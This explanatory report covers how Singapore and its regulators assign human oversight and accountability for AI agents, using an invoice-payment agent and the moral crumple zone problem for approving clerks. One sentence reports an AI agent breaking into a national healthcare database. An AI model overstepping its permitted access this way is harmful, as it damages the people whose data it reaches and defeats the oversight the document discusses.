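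The World Economic Forum, an international organisation that brings together businesses and governments, published a framework called *AI Agents in Action* in November 2025. It has no legal force either. IMDA cites it for the distinction between action-space and autonomy, and notes that "authority" is another word for action-space. The word can cause confusion because an agent's authority to make payments is separate from a clerk's authority to stop them, and a company can easily give the agent plenty of authority but the clerk too little.

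### Ministers on safeguards and on who answers

Singapore's government took a firmer tone in October 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian national healthcare database. On 2 October, Josephine Teo wrote that human oversight should grow with the potential impact of an AI system's action, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*. Four days later she told parliament that Singapore was studying whether high-risk uses need new safety measures. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* lists possibilities including more rigorous testing, independently verifiable evidence that safeguards work, tighter controls on deployment and stronger regulatory oversight.

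Requiring independently verifiable evidence would change human approval the most. If a bank had to prove that its reviewers catch bad payments, showing that its software has an approval button would not be enough. But the government has said only that it is studying these measures.

The Business Times reported that Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, also mentioned the government's review of its existing frameworks. MDDI (2025) had told parliament about the review in almost the same words a year earlier. The government had published IMDA's framework in the meantime, but the review had not yet produced a binding rule on human involvement in agents' actions.

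In November the MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a registry that would let others verify an agent's identity and mandate. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, supported the aims and said the government would assess whether a national registry may eventually be needed. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports Lau's view that trust depends on knowing who an agent is, what it is authorised to do and who is accountable for it. GovTech is building an internal registry of government agents and the officers responsible for them. MAS is working with banks and AI firms on a system to verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through.

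Lau said that agents can act on people's behalf but can't take responsibility in their place. A registry helps people quickly find the officer responsible for an agent, which is useful when the agent misbehaves at night, but it can't show whether that officer was able to prevent the problem.

### Responsibility inside the company

IMDA suggests dividing responsibility among four groups. Decision makers, such as directors and department heads, set the goals, permitted uses, limits on data and escalation process. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent and teach people to use it. Security teams set the basic protections and test them by attacking the system. Users follow the policies, attend training and report problems.

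For the invoice agent, the finance director would decide that it may pay suppliers, the product team would build the approval step, the security team would try to trick it with false invoices, and the clerk would review payments. The director could set the $5,000 limit as a restriction on permitted use, or the product team could set it as part of the design. A company should explicitly assign that decision, because the limit determines which payments are made without human review.

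PwC Singapore, one of IMDA's case studies, divides the work more finely. Its system uses three agents to retrieve material and draft the research and analysis sections of internal reports. Responsibility falls to four parties:

- The use case owner confirms that the system serves a legitimate purpose, and remains accountable for its responsible use and for appropriate human oversight.
- The technology risk team helps assess the risks and advises on controls, such as access rights.
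- The AI Factory, the team that built the system, maintains it, monitors changes to the underlying models and manages updates.
- The users, who are specialists in the subject, check the drafts for accuracy and completeness and approve them before anyone relies on them.

This arrangement usefully separates the person who checks a draft from the person who answers for whether the checking works. If a user misses a wrong figure because the system produced 60 pages only an hour before the deadline, the owner is also accountable. PwC also tells users when a model has changed. This is a fairly easy case, though, because a draft does no harm until somebody uses it, and the reviewers could have written it themselves. Neither advantage applies to a clerk who approves irreversible payments and was hired after the agent took over the work.

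### Responsibility between companies

An agent may combine one company's model, another's platform and a third's connection to a bank. IMDA holds that the organisation deploying the agent remains accountable for its actions. It advises the organisation to cover security, performance and data protection in its contracts with suppliers, and to reconsider the deployment if those contracts leave gaps. If a supplier won't provide logs of the agent's actions or separate credentials for each agent, the organisation can choose another product or keep sensitive data out of this one.

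MAS likewise holds banks accountable for AI that a third party built or runs. If a bank can't bring the risk within its limits, it should consider restricting, suspending or replacing the service. This gives banks a strong incentive to choose suppliers carefully, but a small firm may have little power to make demands of a large AI company.

The AI Act helps such a firm more, at least for high-risk systems, because it places duties directly on the provider. The provider of a recruitment agent must make it possible to override and interrupt the agent, whether or not the customer asked for this. In Singapore, a customer that forgets to negotiate a stop control may not get one. A contract can also make the supplier pay for a loss, but the compensation would come after the harm and would not give the clerk any more control over the next payment.

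### The moral crumple zone

Assigning responsibility for an automated system's failure can be unfair to its human operator. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares operators to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by collapsing in a crash. An operator who serves as a "moral crumple zone" takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft whose behaviour they misunderstood.

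An approval step can also make a person look responsible for errors they had no time to catch. Suppose a clerk receives 400 requests in an eight-hour day and a proper review takes four minutes. The clerk can properly review only 120 of them. If a false invoice is among the other 280 and the clerk approves it to keep up, the log will show the clerk's name and the exact time, but not that a manager set the workload. A better log may therefore make the case against the clerk look more convincing.

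The objection is strongest when most people would have made the same mistake, as most testers did in Anthropic's experiment. If a company's own reviewers did as badly in a similar test, disciplining the one who happened to receive a real attack would not fix the cause.

A defender of named approvers can reply that somebody has to feel responsible. If a request goes to a shared inbox that five people monitor, each may assume that another has checked it. A clerk whose name will appear beside the payment has a reason to compare the account numbers and to complain when requests come too fast. Removing the name would remove that reason and make it harder for the company to learn what went wrong.

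This reply is sound if the clerk can act on the incentive. Even a clerk who is personally responsible cannot properly review 400 payments in a day, so the workload must leave enough time for each one. The request must include the facts needed to judge the payment. The clerk must also be able to refuse without asking a manager first, and without a penalty if a reasonable refusal makes a payment late. It is sensible for the clerk to approve payments if the company punishes late ones every week and discovers wrong ones twice a year.

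Incentives can also make reviewers too cautious. A clerk who can be fired for one bad approval but faces no penalty for a needless refusal will refuse anything unusual. The company should therefore judge reviewers on a fair sample of both approvals and refusals, and investigate why an error was missed before deciding who should answer for it.

| Why the false invoice got through | Who should answer first |
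|---|---|
| The clerk had time, saw a warning about the account and approved anyway | The clerk |
| The workload left 72 seconds per request | The manager who set it |
| The request did not show the account number | The product team |
| The agent could pay without going through the approval step | The product and security teams |
| The clerk refused, and a superior ordered the payment | The superior |

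Several rows can apply at once. The company may need the queue records and a copy of the exact screen the clerk saw to tell them apart, so it should keep these as well as the approval itself. The distinction matters less to outsiders, because an employer is generally liable for mistakes its staff make in the course of their work. The supplier can still claim its money from the company, whichever row applies.
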